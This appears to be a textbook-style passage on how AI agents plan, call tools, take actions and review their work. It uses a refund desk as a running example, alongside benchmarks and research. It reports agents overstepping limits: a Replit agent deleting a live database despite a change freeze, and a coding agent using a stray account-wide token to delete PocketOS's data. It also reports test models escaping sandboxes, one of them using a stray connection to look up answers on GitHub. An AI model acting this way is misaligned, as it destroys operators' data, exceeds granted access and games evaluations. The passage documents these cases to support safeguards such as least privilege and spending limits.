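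In practice, teams of agents use more computation, and buyers want to know whether the extra computation is worth the money. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) reports a test in which two recent models built 50 web applications, both alone and as the lead of up to five subagents working at once. The "effort" setting controls how much the model reasons.

| Model and effort | Score, alone → team | Cost per application | Median time in minutes |
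|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% → 84.9% | $1.22 → $3.07 | 12.4 → 11.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% → 90.4% | $4.82 → $8.54 | 38.4 → 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% → 91.2% | $4.08 → $9.10 | 20.3 → 26.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% → 93.2% | $23.77 → $122 | 74.7 → 174.1 |

Only the gain in the first row was statistically significant. A single Sol agent at maximum effort scored higher still, but it cost about $1.75 more per application and took three times as long as the medium-effort team. Most of the extra cost came from the harness resending each subagent's context to the model at every step. Opus took longer as a team because its lead usually wrote a specification of how the parts should fit together, then sent out builders and testers in waves.

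The agents in all these tests shared one goal. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with defined requests and responses, but struggle when they meet as peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated four such situations, including a group food order and a shared computing budget. Results were worse in all four when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. A designated leader and clear priorities improved results for the shared budget.

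### Whether agents really plan

Planning means choosing actions by working out their consequences. For years, the evidence supported the sceptical view that language models only imitate plans they have seen. A standard test replaces every meaningful name in a problem with a random string. This makes no difference to a classical planner, which searches through states and actions by formal rules, but it used to ruin language models' performance.

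Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, repeated this test with newer models. They generated 360 new problems from eight families, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages, and used a program to verify each plan. The models had no tools and had to write out the whole plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, while the best classical planner solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. Among earlier models, GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues think this increase is probably due to training for reasoning. Some valid plans had more than 200 steps.

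With random names, GPT-5 solved 152 problems, down from 205, so it still relied heavily on familiar words. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only to 231. It often recognised four of the eight families from their structure alone and may have remembered how to solve them, but on the four it never recognised, it solved just seven fewer problems in total. That result is hard to explain as imitation. The planners still needed far less computation, often seconds on one processor, and kept a large advantage in some families, such as Rovers, where the best planner solved 34 problems and Gemini solved 16.

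Huang and colleagues locate a more specific weakness. They analysed 1,040 planning questions statistically and found that two separate abilities explained the answers best. One is judging whether an action is possible now and what it would change. The other is reasoning about the whole problem, such as whether a goal is reachable at all or which conditions every route to it must pass through. (At the refund desk, confirmed eligibility is such a condition for any proper refund.) In their model the chance of a correct answer is a product,

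p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the difficulty of the question in each respect, and σ converts the difference into a probability. If the two factors are 0.9 and 0.2, the chance of success is only 0.18, however good the model is at judging single actions. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but hardly affected the second. These models were far smaller than the ones that rival classical planners, so the same limit may not apply at the frontier.

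An agent needs that second ability to determine when to give up. Dignum and Dignum give the example of an agent that must fly someone from Amsterdam to Paris. A traditional agent with an explicit goal can search every connection within a sensible corridor and then stop, instead of booking a route through Rome. Language-model agents have no such built-in stopping rule and can get stuck in loops, as the web agents did.

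None of these puzzles tests replanning, because everything is known from the start and nothing unexpected happens. There is less evidence on how well agents replan. Paliskara and colleagues simulated group food orders, where agents sometimes failed because they ordered before taking account of what the others had written. Blocking each agent from ordering until it had read its messages fixed more of the failed orders than rerunning them did. The agents could apparently adapt once they had the new information, but didn't reliably look for it.

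Long autonomous projects are the best evidence on the other side. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a lead agent and 999 helpers took 28.7 hours to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check line by line, with no researcher directing the work. The lead divided up the problem, and the agents claimed tasks and shared notes through a common database. An agent that could only react to the latest observation would not get far with such a project.

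The agents didn't have to plan the whole proof, however. Anthropic gave them a list of 60 statements to prove, 59 of them milestones on the way to the theorem, and a one-sentence sketch of the classical proof. The harness also reminded the lead 19 times how much time remained. The agents were also given 47 proved lemmas from an earlier project, which took dozens of agents and a researcher 11 days. The first attempts in that project failed because the agents lost track of the state of the work. They succeeded after moving to a platform that stored the plan outside the models, as a graph linking each statement to the smaller ones it depended on.

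The puzzles show that the best models can work out long plans unaided when they have all the facts. The Fermat project shows that a model with a harness and good milestones can carry out a plan over many hours, but not how much of the success came from foresight and how much from persistent trial and error. The proof checker rejected every faulty step, so a bad plan wasted the agents' time and did little other harm, but a payment tool doesn't protect a refund agent in this way.

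## Acting: tool calls, permissions and side effects

When the refund agent decides to pay €108, it only writes a few lines of text. Several pieces of ordinary software handle that text before any money reaches the customer's bank account.

The work starts before the run, when an engineer describes the payment tool. The description gives the tool's name, explains briefly what it does, and lists the details that every request must contain, with the type of each. The harness puts this description in the context. To use the tool, the model writes a matching request, typically in JSON, a text format made of named fields that programs can read. A request for the refund might look like this:

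```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "issue_refund",
            "arguments": {"order_id": "A-1047",
                          "amount_cents": 10800}}}
```

The harness first validates the request by checking that the text is proper JSON, that a tool called issue_refund exists, and that both arguments are present and of the right type. If the model wrote "€108" where the tool expects a whole number of cents, the harness returns an error message, and the model can correct itself at the next step. Validation catches only malformed requests, so an amount of 12000, which ignores the restocking fee, would pass even though the correct amount is 10800.

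The harness or a person then checks whether the agent may use this tool on this order for this amount. If the call is approved, the harness sends the request to the payment service with an access token, a kind of password that never needs to enter the model's context. The service replies with a refund number or an error such as "order already refunded", and the harness adds the reply to the context.

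Sometimes the harness sends a request and gets no reply. The agent's context then doesn't show whether the customer has the money.

### A shared standard for connecting tools

Without a common format, engineers have to write a separate connector for every pairing of agent and service, so ten agents and twenty services would need 200. With a shared standard, each agent and each service needs only one connector, or thirty in total. The best-known standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. A service runs an MCP server, a program that lists the available tools and accepts requests to use them. A client inside the harness sends the requests. The refund request above is a shortened version of MCP's format.

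The Model Context Protocol (2026) release post of 28 July reports close to half a billion downloads a month for the main developer kits and describes a substantial redesign. Previously, client and server opened a session, and the server could store a record of what had happened in it. Now every request carries all the information the server needs. If a tool has to keep track of something between calls, it gives the model a handle, such as a reference number, which the model passes back as an argument. The protocol's developers found that this works better than hidden session data, because the model can read the handle and pass it from one tool to the next.

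Each request must now also name its tool in a header, a label outside the main message. A company can therefore block issue_refund for a whole group of agents without opening their messages. It can't enforce a maximum refund that way, because the amount is inside the message.

MCP has competitors, some of which connect agents to each other instead of to tools. Sander and colleagues compared nine protocols and found no universally accepted standard. They expect several to remain in use as layers of one system, because no single protocol is likely to be versatile, efficient and easy to adopt at once. A request can be correctly formatted under any of these protocols and still do damage, for example by deleting a database.

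### Running code and controlling a screen

A tool can also accept a whole program as its argument. An agent that has to correct 500 orders can write a short script and run it once instead of making 500 separate tool calls. This makes the permission check much weaker. The harness can identify issue_refund as a call that moves money, but what a script does may depend on files, passwords and network connections that do not appear in the request.

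Other agents work through the screen, which lets them use software that has no interface for programs. The harness takes a screenshot, the model names a position to click or some text to type, and the harness performs the action and takes another screenshot. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of such agents from XLANG Lab and collaborators, Claude models acted through a dedicated tool, while the others wrote short Python snippets to move the mouse and press keys. The harness paused for three seconds after each action so the screen could update. A window can still move between the screenshot and the click, and one task tests for this with a moving pop-up. Permission checks are also awkward, because "click at 640, 410" doesn't show that the button there is labelled "Pay".

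Most agents act through both code and the screen. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, files and direct requests to services, while Claude Opus 4.7 devoted about 37% to code and the same share to the screen. GPT-5.5's approach suited tasks with well-structured data but did worse when a rule appeared only on pages that a human user would click through.

### How well agents act

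Agents are now very reliable on short desktop tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, listed the best system at 90.2% on 7 August. Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% using only the screen. But a typical task in the original OSWorld takes a person only about two minutes.

The 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim by reading the company's guidelines, gathering receipts from an email account and a bank's website, and filling in an old-fashioned web form. A new email changes the task halfway through, and the agent has to ask the user about a discrepancy before submitting anything. The graders check the final state of the computer against an average of 27 points per task. They report the share of tasks completed in full and a partial score, which gives credit when only some of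 the points are met.

In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% but completed 20.6% of the tasks. None of the models compared by task length finished any task that takes a person longer than 163 minutes. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 had a partial score of 77.9% and completed 41.7% of the tasks, according to the benchmark tracker Steel.dev. The comparison is rough because Anthropic had changed some of the tasks and the grading, but those changes probably don't fully explain why the completion rate doubled in three months.

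Companies tend to advertise the partial score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives 72.6% for the model of that name, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with time per task down from 75 minutes to about 40. Steel.dev lists the 72.6% as a partial score on a subset of the tasks. Partly completing an expense claim may be worse than not starting it, since an agent that submits the form with the wrong amount creates work for someone else.

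Results on other kinds of tool use are just as uneven. Claude Fable 5 scored 84.3% in June 2026 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, according to Agentpedia. On AutomationBench, which tests chains of automated steps, MindStudio reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% in September, more than double its predecessor's 18.1%.

### Side effects, repeats and actions that can't be undone

An agent can also complete its task but do damage along the way. *OSWorld 2.0* includes separate checks for this. One agent uploaded a software project as instructed but also published a secret access key in one of the files. Another noticed that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free disk space, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, and filled the disk. A test of only the finished work would have missed both problems.

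Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* that acting in a loop raises problems that a single answer does not, because errors accumulate from one round to the next and some actions are irreversible. Accumulating errors can make the problem of irreversible actions worse. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then compound it with actions that build on it.

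A lost reply can be enough to cause a double refund. Suppose the payment service pays the €108, but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. After thirty seconds the harness reports a timeout, which the model treats as a failed payment, so it sends the request again. The refund desk's payment tool rejects a second refund on the same order only after the first has been recorded. If the bank is still processing the first, both requests go through and the customer receives €216.

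The standard remedy is to make the operation idempotent, which means that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. If s is the state of the environment and f the operation, then

f(f(s)) = f(s)

Setting a delivery address is naturally idempotent. Paying money isn't, but engineers can make it so by attaching a unique key to each payment. The service records the key before it pays, and if a request with the same key arrives later, it returns the stored result without paying again. The harness has to create the key once and reuse it for every retry. If the model made up a new key each time, the service would treat the retry as a separate payment.

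When a tool needs the user's confirmation, an MCP server now returns "input_required", and the client sends the original call again with the user's answer attached. Because the client sends the call twice, a well-written tool requests confirmation before it changes anything.

The actions open to a shop's agent differ widely in what a repeat or a mistake would cost:

| Action | If it runs twice | If it was a mistake |
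|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | No effect | Nothing to undo |
| Change a delivery address | Same result as once | Restore the old address, if the parcel hasn't left |
| Refund €108 | €216 paid, unless a key or check stops it | Ask the customer to return the money |
| Send a reply | Two messages | Send a correction |
| Delete a customer record | Nothing left to delete | Restore a backup, if there is one |

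### A payment that nobody checked

The refund desk has another weakness, which can appear even without a retry. Its written procedure requires an eligibility check before any payment, but its payment tool accepts a request without one. The procedure is text in the model's context, and if the model follows it 97% of the time, about 30 of every thousand refunds go out unchecked. Some of those customers would have qualified anyway, so the shop's accounts would show nothing unusual.

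Stronger wording in the procedure might make such lapses rarer, but it wouldn't make the check compulsory. In an example reported by Fortune (2025), the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin declared a freeze on all changes while testing a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted a live database anyway, with data on more than 1,200 executives. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data.

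A precondition enforced in software closes the gap. The shop can redesign the two tools so that the eligibility check returns a handle, for example "R-58". The shop's own database links R-58 to order A-1047, an amount of €108 and an expiry time. The payment tool no longer accepts an order number or an amount. It accepts only a handle:

```
{"name": "issue_refund",
 "arguments": {"authorisation": "R-58"}}
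```

Before paying, the tool looks up R-58 and refuses unless the handle exists, has not expired and has not already been used for a payment. An agent that skips the eligibility check has no handle to send, so it gets an error and has to run the check before it can make a payment. The new design also prevents the agent from mistyping the amount, and a retry with the same handle can't pay twice, provided the tool marks the handle as used in the same operation that starts the payment.

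The precondition guarantees only that the check took place. If the check relies on an outdated policy, R-58 will authorise the wrong amount and the tool will pay it. The agent can still promise the customer something false in its reply. Engineers have to find each rule that matters and build it into a tool, which is practical for a refund desk with seven tools but much harder for an agent that can run any program it writes.

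### Limiting the damage

The most useful way to limit such an agent is to restrict what it can access. The principle of least privilege is to give each program only the access its task requires. The refund agent needs to read orders and request refunds, so its access token shouldn't also let it change prices or read the staff payroll.

Convenience works against this principle. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the version of events from Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the data. While working on an unrelated problem, the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send a delete command straight to Railway's servers. Railway offered tokens limited to a single project, but this one covered the entire account.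 Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token hadn't made clear which kind to choose.

Spending limits cap losses without requiring anyone to foresee how they will happen. If the payment service refuses refunds above €200 and stops at €2,000 a day, the agent can wrongly pay out at most €2,000 in a day. The payment service or the harness has to enforce the limit, because the model might not follow a limit that is only in its instructions.

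A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent can run code without reaching anything else. It is better suited to testing a program than to a task like paying refunds, which eventually has to reach a real bank. The isolation can also fail. TechTarget describes a series of incidents in the summer of 2026 in which models got out of test sandboxes, including the OpenAI models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In several cases, the models exploited an unintended opening. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, for instance, used a stray internet connection to look up answers on the code-sharing site GitHub.

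A dry run shows what a command would do without doing it. Railway's dashboard, for example, collects changes into a list that the user can review and discard before they take effect. The preview helps only if somebody reads it and the system doesn't change before the real run.

When prevention fails, the operator needs a way to undo the agent's actions. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the system's state, and a rollback returns the system to it. This works for files and databases but not for money or messages that have left the company. Delayed deletion also helps, because it keeps deleted data recoverable for a set time. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted data for 48 hours, but the route that the agent used deleted it immediately and made the backups appear to be gone too. PocketOS was out of service for 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company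 database in nine seconds*. Railway recovered the data and has since extended the 48-hour delay to every route.

### How one command deleted a course platform

*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata), describes the best-documented loss of this kind, which happened on 26 February 2026. Grigorev, who runs a platform for online data engineering courses, was using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent worked with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems. Terraform lists everything it manages in a state file, and its "destroy" command deletes whatever is on that list.

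Claude had advised Grigorev to keep the new website separate from the course platform, but he put them together to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without the file, Terraform had no record of the existing systems and started to build duplicates. He noticed the long list of new items, stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates.

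While the agent was doing so, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the entire course platform. He didn't notice. The agent then wrote that it would switch to "terraform destroy" because this would be cleaner than deleting the items one by one. That seemed logical to him, so he let it continue. The command deleted the platform's network, servers and database, along with the database's automatic backups. The deleted data included two and a half years of homework and projects.

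AWS found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows. He had upgraded his support contract during the night to get a faster response, which added about 10% to his bill.

The disaster began with a small setup mistake on the new laptop (Fortune, 2026), but the mistake did no lasting harm until the agent swapped the state files. After the swap, the same command that would have removed a few duplicates removed everything. A filter that checked only the command's wording could not have distinguished the two cases.

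Grigorev blamed himself for relying too heavily on the agent and on backups he had never fully tested. He made these changes:

- The agent no longer runs Terraform commands or writes files for it. He reads every plan and runs the commands himself.
- He keeps additional backups that Terraform doesn't manage.
- Every night, a program restores the latest backup to a new database and checks that it can read the data.
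- Both Terraform and AWS now refuse to delete the database until someone switches off the protection.
- The state file is in shared online storage instead of on one laptop.

The separate backups matter most for recovery, and the nightly test shows that they work. Deletion protection is weaker because, as Grigorev points out, anyone with sufficient access can turn it off with another command. That would include an agent. Taking the commands away from the agent is effective but removes much of the reason for using one.

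Grigorev was also considering separate AWS accounts for development and live systems. This would have addressed the original problem more directly, because an agent with access only to the development account could not have deleted the course platform, even if it had run the same command on the same state file. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he discussed why such access boundaries matter more than trying to block every dangerous command.

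## Reflecting: checking results and revising

Suppose the refund agent has paid €108 but drafts a reply that promises the customer €120. It could reread the draft for faults, using only what is already in its context. It could look up the payment in the shop's database and compare the two amounts. It could also save a note for later runs, such as "copy the amount from the payment record". Researchers use "reflection" for all three: self-review, checks against outside evidence and storing lessons. They work differently, and some are much better supported by research than others.

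### Reviewing a draft

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, turned self-review into a simple loop in which one model does all the work.

1. The model writes a draft.
2. The harness shows the same model the task and the draft, and asks for specific feedback.
3. If the feedback meets a stopping condition, or the loop has reached its limit (four rounds in the original experiments), the harness returns the latest draft.
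4. Otherwise the model writes a new draft with all the earlier drafts and feedback in its context, and the loop goes back to step 2.

In the original results, which are now dated, GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 gained about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks. GPT-4's revised chat replies won 74.6% of comparisons, and the share of programs it sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. On maths problems, however, its score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths answers was that everything looked good. One wrong line in a consistent-looking calculation is harder to recognise than a dull reply.

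### When revision helps

Revision can fix a wrong draft or spoil a right one. Let a be the share of first drafts that are right (it no longer stands for an action), f the chance of fixing a wrong draft and b the chance of spoiling a right one. After one revision, the right answers are the right drafts that survived and the wrong drafts that the model fixed:

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

Subtracting the original accuracy a gives the change:

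(1 − a)f − ab

If 800 of a model's 1,000 first drafts are right (a = 0.8) and revision fixes 30% of the wrong ones (f = 0.3), it corrects 60 drafts. If revision also spoils 5% of the right drafts (b = 0.05), it loses 40, and accuracy rises by 2 percentage points. At b = 0.10 it loses 80, and accuracy falls by 2 points. The gains and losses cancel at b = 0.075. For a model that gets 95% of its first drafts right, with the same f, they cancel at about b = 0.016, because fewer drafts need fixing and more can be spoiled.

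Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured these rates for 29 open models. Two of the results show how much the starting accuracy matters:

| Model and task | First answers right | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school maths | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, yes/no questions on a text | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 points |

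Both models fixed the same share of their wrong answers. The larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still fell. Revising every answer reduced accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task.

The formula gives equal weight to correcting a wrong answer and spoiling a correct one. If spoiling a correct refund costs the shop twice as much as fixing a wrong one saves, the second term must be doubled, and even b = 0.05 produces a loss in the example above.

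### The 2023 result

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer and answer again. In one version, the models had no outside help. In the other, the researchers compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the process as soon as the model got it right.

| Model | Test | First answer | Two rounds, no help | Stopped when right |
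|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | School maths | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4 | School maths | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | Common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Stopping at the right answer sets b to zero, so accuracy can't fall. On a multiple-choice test, it also lets the model keep guessing until it picks the right option. Several earlier reports of successful self-correction relied on this kind of help, which a working agent doesn't have.

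Huang and colleagues also re-examined a Self-Refine task in which the model had to write text covering a long list of concepts. The requirements were clearer in the feedback prompt than in the first prompt. When they put the full requirements in the first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8%, and revision reduced the score to 75.1%.

### Models trained to check themselves

Those models had learned little about revising their own answers. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Gemini models on two attempts at each problem. Rewarding correct answers alone tends to teach a model to give its best answer first and not revise it. So they first trained the models to improve their second attempt while keeping the first close to what they would have written before this training. They then trained both attempts together,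 with a bonus for improvement from the first to the second.

Before this training, a model's accuracy on a set of maths problems fell by 11.2 percentage points when it revised its answers. Afterwards, revision raised accuracy by 4.4 points, mainly because the model had learned to leave right answers alone. The share of all problems on which it changed a right answer to a wrong one fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share on which it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%.

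Reasoning models now do much of their checking inside the chain of thought, before anyone asks for a revision. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined eight of these models on five sets of maths problems and located every point where a model reached a possible answer. More than 90% of the reflections after the first answer left it unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the total but added only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. This method doesn't count errors that a model corrects before its first answer, so it probably understates the value of checking.

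Training on reflection still helps, mostly by improving the first answer. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on solutions with either one or six successive answers, using the same amount of text. Training on six answers led to scores about 4 points higher, and nearly all of the gain was in first answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) likewise found that training a model only to judge its own solutions made it better at producing them. But such training has to build on existing ability. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that models that reasoned poorly in Korean did not learn to correct themselves in that language through reinforcement learning.

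People seem to benefit more than models from reviewing their own answers. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, gave people and five models the same questions twice, the second time with their first answers attached. People's average score on multiple-choice maths rose from 83.0% to 88.0%. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, rose from 94.8% to 95.3%, and the other four models scored the same or slightly worse. When the task was to infer a film's rating from a review, people's second guesses were closer to the actual rating than their first, but every model's were further from it. Two GPT-5 models showed the same general pattern.

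Tao and colleagues argue that a model can't become more certain of the right answer by rereading its own answer, because that answer contains no new information. Their argument leaves out the extra computation that a second pass provides. In a logic puzzle, the question fully determines the solution, but a model may still need a second pass to find it.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested self-review on puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. The model had to choose true or false for each variable so that a whole formula came out true, and it could check its answer by filling in the values. Self-review raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% without changing any right answers to wrong ones. On expert multiple-choice questions, which offer no such check, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of all answers but changed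 9.3% from right to wrong. Self-review therefore looks worthwhile when an agent is checking arithmetic or a list of explicit requirements, and much less so when it is reconsidering a judgement.

Some apparent corrections only repair formatting. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) separated answers whose content changed from answers that the scoring program could read in only one of the two rounds. In five tests on two large models, self-review appeared to raise scores by as much as 27.5 points, but none of the net gain came from changed content. Zhang counts unreadable answers as wrong, so the small Llama model's big improvement may come partly from formatting repairs.

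### Separate verifiers

A verifier checks work that it didn't produce. It may be a test program, a database query, a person or another model. For example, a few lines of code can compare the amount in the refund agent's reply with the payment record. That code would catch the false promise of €120 every time, but it wouldn't detect that the reply was rude or that the shop had applied the wrong policy.

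A verifier can have evidence that the author lacked. It also doesn't have to read the reasoning that led to the draft, which might persuade it of the same mistake. And it can leave a good draft alone. If the agent revises only what the verifier flags, the formula becomes

(1 − a)df − aqb

where d is the share of wrong drafts that the verifier flags and q the share of right drafts that it flags by mistake. Chen and colleagues use this form for models that revise only when their confidence is low. Take the losing case from before, with a = 0.8, f = 0.3 and b = 0.10, and add a verifier with d = 0.9 and q = 0.1. If f and b are the same for flagged drafts as for the rest, accuracy now rises by 4.6 points instead of falling by 2.

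After a verifier identifies a wrong answer, the agent still has to find a better one. When Tao and colleagues told models which of their answers were wrong, some models still chose replacements less accurately than if they had guessed at random. A failed test that shows the expected and actual results gives an agent more information for revising its answer than the word "wrong" does.

A second copy of the same model is a convenient verifier, but a weaker one than an independent verifier. The copy starts with a fresh context, so the reasoning that produced the draft doesn't bias it. But it has the same weights, so it will tend to share any errors the model learned in training. Suppose 10% of a model's drafts are wrong. If an independent verifier misses a fifth of those, 2% of all drafts are wrong and go undetected. If a copy misses 70% of them because it shares most of the model's learned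 errors, the figure is 7%.

Huang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers to school maths problems over two rounds, and the copies got 83.0% of the problems right using nine responses in total. A majority vote over nine independent answers got 88.2% right, so the criticism helped less than trying again. Voting removes random slips, but not errors that most of the copies make.

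A different model should share fewer of the original model's errors, but it also has to be good enough to correct them. When Tao and colleagues had five models revise one another's maths answers, only DeepSeek-R1, the strongest, improved the work of most of the others.

### Storing a lesson

Self-review and verification end with the run. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, added a memory that carries over to the next attempt.

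1. The agent attempts the task.
2. An evaluator, which can be a test program, a simple rule or a language model, scores the trajectory.
3. If the attempt succeeded, the loop stops.
4. If it failed, a language model reads the trajectory and the score, and writes down what went wrong and what to do differently.
5. The harness stores this lesson, usually keeping only the last one to three, and starts a new attempt with the stored lessons in the context.

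In the household game ALFWorld, one agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up the mug but failed because it went to the wrong desk. It then recorded a lesson saying which desk had the lamp, and succeeded on the next attempt. With this method, a ReAct agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over repeated attempts. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-4's score rose from 80% to 91%. These results are historical too, but the design is still in use. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) implements it with at most three lessons, dropping the oldest to make room for a new one.

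The lessons depended on a sound evaluator. For the programming problems, the agent wrote its own tests and ran them. Shinn and colleagues removed parts of the system on 50 hard problems to see what each contributed:

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 60% |
| Written reflection, no tests | 52% |
| Tests, no written reflection | 60% |
| Both | 68% |

Without tests, the agent couldn't tell whether its programs already worked, and it damaged good ones. The differences are only four problems in each direction, but they are consistent with later evidence on self-review.

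On MBPP, another set of problems, Reflexion did slightly worse than GPT-4 alone, at 77.1% against 80.1%. Of the programs that passed the agent's own tests, 16.3% were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. The same model wrote both the program and the tests, so a misreading of the problem could end up in both.

A lesson from reflection adds text to the model's context without retraining the model. In the policy notation π(a | s; θ), it changes the state s and leaves the weights θ unchanged. An engineer can read, correct or delete the lesson, or give it to a different model. But the lesson takes up space in the context and works only in runs where the harness retrieves it, and even then the model may not follow it. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a growing role for this kind of learning while a model is in use, alongside learning in training. *Re-ReST* (2024) combines the two by using reflections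 to produce better examples and then training the agent on them, which does change the weights.

### When the lesson is wrong

A bad lesson can do more harm than a bad draft, which affects one customer, because it can affect every later run that retrieves it. Suppose the shop's eligibility service is down for an afternoon, and the agent saves the note "The eligibility check doesn't work for headphones, so skip it." The next day the service is running again. If 200 later runs retrieve the note and follow it, the shop makes 200 unchecked payments, unless its payment tool blocks them. An agent that skips the check also never sees it succeed, so it gets no evidence that the note is wrong.

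Reflexion's experiments provide little evidence about this danger, because the agent mostly used its lessons to retry the task that had produced them. A note about which desk has the lamp is harmless when the agent retries in the same room, but would mislead it in a different one. A lesson used with later customers has to generalise from what may be a single failure.

Models aren't very good at writing such lessons. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to invent or find trick questions that met a few explicit rules. For each question that failed, the model explained the failure, wrote itself advice and tried again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. But when an attempt with advice failed, it repeated the original type of fault about 84% of the time, only slightly less than the 89%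 for attempts without advice. Much of the improvement seems to have come from trying again.

Longer-lived memories may have the same weakness. *Phantom Gains* (2026) cites research by Lin and colleagues in which agents that accumulated experience often made no real use of it. These experiments concern lessons that fail to help. A lesson that an agent ignores can't do much harm, but wrong lessons will matter more as agents get better at following their own notes. The shop can test a new lesson by running the agent on old requests with and without it, and keep it only if the results improve. It can also store each lesson with the observation that prompted it, such as the date of the outage for "skip the check".

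## Autonomy: how much is delegated and how far it can be relied on

An agent's autonomy is how much it decides and does without a person's approval or correction. It depends on the agent's capability (what it can finish), its permission (what it may do) and practice (what people actually let it do). For example, a shop's refund agent may be able to settle a €500 request correctly, but it can't pay if the payment service blocks refunds above €200. A manager may also insist on checking every smaller refund before it is paid, so in practice the agent pays nothing alone.

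An agent's permissions can also exceed its capability. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had access to the whole account, which nobody would have given it deliberately. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes autonomy as produced jointly by the model, the user and the software between them. A test of the model alone therefore can't determine how autonomous an agent will be.

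### Two scales of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), whose scale Anthropic cites, define five levels by the role that the person plays.

| Person's role | Division of work | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person directs and the agent helps on request | A colleague has the agent look up the order, then decides and pays |
| Collaborator | Both plan and act | The colleague works out the amount while the agent drafts the reply |
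| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice | The agent asks whether an opened box counts as used, then continues |
| Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or a step is risky | The colleague confirms each payment |
| Observer | The agent acts alone and the person can stop it | The colleague watches the day's payments |

Mohammadi's refund desk falls between the last two levels because nobody confirms an eligible refund, but the agent hands four of the six types of cases to a colleague.

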